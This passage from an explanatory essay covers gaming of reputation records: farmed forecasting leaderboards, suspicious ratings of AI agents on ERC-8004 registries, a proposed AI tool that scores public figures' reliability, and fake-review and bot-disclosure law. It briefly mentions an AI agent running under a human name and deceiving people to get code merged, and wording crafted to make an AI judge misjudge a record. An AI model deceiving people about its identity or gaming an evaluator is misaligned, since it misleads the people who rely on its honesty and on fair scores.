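An employer can learn a lot about a programmer in an hour, but assessing a forecaster takes much longer, because forecasts take weeks or months to resolve and an advantage as small as Dan's takes hundreds of questions to show up. Organisations that recruit forecasters therefore have good reason to rely on existing leaderboards. There is no well-documented case of one hiring somebody because of a farmed record, but a simple example shows how other people's farming could hurt an honest forecaster.

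Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to skilled forecasters. An organisation shortlists every account above a certain score. Half of the skilled accounts make the shortlist, and 2% of the rest make it by luck. The shortlist then has 25 skilled forecasters and 19 lucky ones, so 57% are skilled. If an operator adds 1,000 accounts that only guess, about 20 more lucky accounts will make the list and the skilled share will drop to 39%. A high score is then weaker evidence of skill, even though the skilled forecasters have done nothing different.

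If each recruit needs a $3,000 paid trial, finding one skilled forecaster used to cost an average of $5,280 and now costs $7,680. If the organisation ignored the leaderboard and picked accounts at random, it would need an average of 40 trials, costing $120,000, because only 50 of the 2,000 accounts are skilled. Ignoring a damaged record can therefore be a much bigger mistake than relying on it. The organisation could also require five years of results, but that would exclude talented newcomers and still admit an operator who opened his accounts five years ago.

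### When software reads the ratings

A program that hires AI agents may only be able to follow fixed rules. If its owner sets it to hire any agent with an average rating above 90, it will hire one whose ratings all arrived in the same minute.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that removing suspicious ratings would leave most of the rated ERC-8004 agents on the Base blockchain with no score. A program that accepts unrated agents would then accept almost any agent. If it rejected them, it would shut out most of the market, including honest agents that haven't yet had a genuine customer.

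The amounts at stake have been tiny so far, and the study doesn't show that any program lost money by trusting a false rating. A company whose agents made larger purchases couldn't clean up the public registry by itself. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations whose agents work on the open internet depend on infrastructure they don't control. The company could still keep its own list of agents that had served it well, though it would then be slow to try new ones.

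### Scoring what public figures have said

Automation might also make honest records easier to find. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a "reliability tracking" tool in its *Design Sketches* (2025). The tool would show readers how reliable a politician, commentator or company has been, and warn them about those with bad records.

1. Collect a person's past public statements.
2. Take a sample of specific claims, record when the person made each one, and sort them into types such as factual claims, predictions and promises.
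3. Have an AI judge whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the person kept the promises on time.
4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, and let readers see how the tool reached it or change the method.

The tool could also show patterns by topic. For example, it might show that an executive is reliable about her company's finances but regularly promises products too early.

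Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the AI checks and how carefully. Suppose it checks 500 claims and uses 4,000 tokens on each (tokens are the pieces of text AI companies charge for). At $10 per million tokens, the total is $20. That's a lot for one reader to pay, but if 10,000 readers share the result, it comes to 0.2 cents each.

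For vague claims, Forethought's best guess is to take a weighted average over the plausible meanings. Suppose a commentator says there is "a real chance" of a strike, and the tool gives a 50% weight to his having meant 30%, a 30% weight to 60% and a 20% weight to 90%. If the tool averages the Brier scores of the three readings, he gets 0.295 if the strike happens and 0.315 if it doesn't. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

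This method automatically penalises vagueness. The average score equals the score of the average reading (here 51%) plus the variance of the readings, so a statement does worse the more its possible readings differ. If the tool averaged the readings first and scored the resulting 51%, the penalty would disappear. Either way, the result depends on the weights, and the commentator's supporters and critics would probably choose different ones.

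Forethought worries that the tool could reward people for being boring or for deleting statements that turned out badly, and suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. The first worry is Clara's strategy applied to ordinary speech. Suppose 300 of a politician's 1,000 claims are false, so her record is 70% accurate. Her staff then have an AI publish 5,000 true but trivial statements in her name. Now only 300 of her 6,000 claims are false, and a random sample will be about 95% accurate. Tracking interesting claims would catch this crude version, but somebody has to define "interesting", and speechwriters would learn the definition. It might work better to score all politicians on the same list of important issues and show when one of them has said nothing about an issue.

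There is a good case that cheap AI fact-checking would favour honesty. Suppose a false claim earns a commentator $1,000 and exposure would cost him $20,000 in future income. Lying pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 5%. Human fact-checkers may examine only one claim in a hundred, but an AI might examine half. Honest commentators would benefit without having to do anything new. The AI also selects which claims to check, so a commentator can't show readers only his successes.

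The more people rely on a score, the more it is worth manipulating, because polishing a record takes about the same effort whether a hundred people or a million read the score. If everyone uses the same AI judge, wording that makes it misjudge a record misleads all of them at once. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps create rival tools, and it says the rating tool's makers could be sued. It recommends a transparent method that outsiders can audit.

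The case for checking is strongest for statements people made before such a tool existed, because they weren't trying to score well on it. Once a score matters, people will start writing for it. Forethought says early prototypes exist, but no version is widely used, so there is no direct evidence of how much people would change what they say.

### What the law covers

Much of the relevant law concerns fake customers. Since October 21, 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited businesses, including individual sellers, from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also prohibits them from buying reviews that they know, or should know, are fake. The rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the review. The FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, at the rate set in January 2025. The EU has banned fake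 consumer reviews since May 2022, and the UK since April 2025.

The FTC's rule also prohibits buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots, to make someone look more important for a commercial purpose. This might cover a start-up that buys GitHub stars to impress investors, if a court accepted that stars measure social media influence. It is also unclear whether the rule covers reviews in the ERC-8004 registries, because it applies to evaluations by consumers or supposed consumers, and many of the reviewers there may be programs.

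Rules about undisclosed bots cover less than they seem to. Most of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, even though an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The article requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though they had until December 2, 2026 to do this for systems already on the market.

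The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI falls on the system's provider, not its users, so someone who runs another company's agent under a human name may not be breaking this part of the Act. Users have separate duties covering deepfakes and some AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. An election forecast might count, but a patch for a calendar app almost certainly wouldn't. Kai Gritun appeared in February, before any of these duties applied.

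Since July 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law probably wouldn't cover an agent that deceived people only to get its code merged.

US commodities law prohibits wash trading on regulated exchanges, which include some prediction markets. None of these laws specifically prohibits choosing easy questions, forecasting the base rate every time, copying the crowd or sending correct but trivial pull requests. Opening a thousand forecasting accounts and showing people the luckiest one may break a site's terms, but it usually involves no fake review or fake customer.

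The law can still apply to how someone advertises such a record. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a true statement can be deceptive if it creates a false impression. Ana is free to answer a hundred easy questions and publish her score. But if she sold election forecasts by telling customers that a score of 0.0475 proved she was better than Ben, the FTC could act against her.
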